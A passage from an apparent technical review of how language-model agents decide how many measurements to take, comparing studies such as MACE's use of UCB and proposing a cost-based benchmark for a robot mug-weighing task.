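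Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, uses a version of UCB to choose which other model to consult, and the language model only writes the answers. The algorithm adds a bonus for choices whose results are still uncertain in the current situation. MACE improved performance on several benchmarks. Prompting the agents to balance exploration against exploitation, with the same information, often did worse than choosing at random. Choi and colleagues also proved that, under a simplified model of the problem, MACE's total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, while always choosing the option with the best record can make regret grow linearly.

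This result favours having the language model interpret the task and an explicit rule choose the samples. In a weighing agent, the model could operate the arm and read the sensor, while a short program runs the likelihood-ratio test and chooses the next object to lift. These agents already write code, so they could write this program themselves. Astra wrote small programs to control the arm, but it ran no statistical test in its mug run and did not need one, because the masses were so far apart.

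### What a comparison with the optimum would need

None of the six studies calculated how many readings an optimal agent would take. They differ in what they use as a reference:

| Study | What it measures | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Objects identified and tasks completed | None |
| Maurya and colleagues | Understanding, plans and tasks completed | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Tasks completed and quality of the final device | Best known design, calculated from the hidden properties |
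| Jain and colleagues | Error of the predictions | True later state |
| Choi and colleagues | How often the agent chose the better option | UCB |
| Austin and colleagues | Regret and number of options tried | Always choosing the best option, and UCB |

Gao and colleagues come closest to a computed optimum, but their reference measures only how much better the delivered device could have been, not whether the agent used its trials well. UCB is a good rule but not an optimal one, so an agent that matches it could still do better.

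The mug task needs only a few changes to allow the full comparison. Its designers would have to state the noise or add a known amount, such as 0.5 N per lift. They would also have to draw the masses from a prior instead of using one fixed set, for example independently and uniformly between 0.18 and 0.72 kg in every episode. Without varied masses, an evaluator cannot test the prediction that an agent should sample longer when the two best arms are close. The scoring would need a penalty for each lift, such as 0.01 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The instruction and the scoring program would also have to let the agent decide how many lifts to make.

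With these choices, one lift of each mug gives the wrong answer in about one episode in seven, instead of almost never, so the agent should sometimes continue. Suppose it has lifted each mug once and is considering lifting the two heaviest again. If their readings differ by 0.5 N, the chance of a wrong answer is about 24%, and the two extra lifts reduce it to about 18%. This lowers the expected loss from a wrong answer by 0.06, which is more than the 0.02 penalty for the lifts, so the agent should lift both again. If the readings differ by 1 N, the chance falls only from 7.9% to 7.3%, and the agent should answer. The two choices are about equally good at a difference of 0.75 N, or 76 g, and the readings are closer than that in roughly a third of episodes. These figures treat all small differences in mass as equally likely and look only one pair of lifts ahead. An evaluator could find a more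 accurate optimum by numerically solving the recursion for the value of continuing.

The evaluator would then record every lift and reading, and compare the agent's total cost with that of the optimal policy on the same masses. This comparison needs many more episodes than the three that Diao and colleagues ran for each agent. With 200 episodes, an error rate near 14% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Run one after another at Astra's average of 11.5 minutes each, those episodes would take about 38 hours. Commands that always work, like those in Gao and colleagues' additional experiment, would shorten the runs and keep dropped mugs from counting as errors of judgement.
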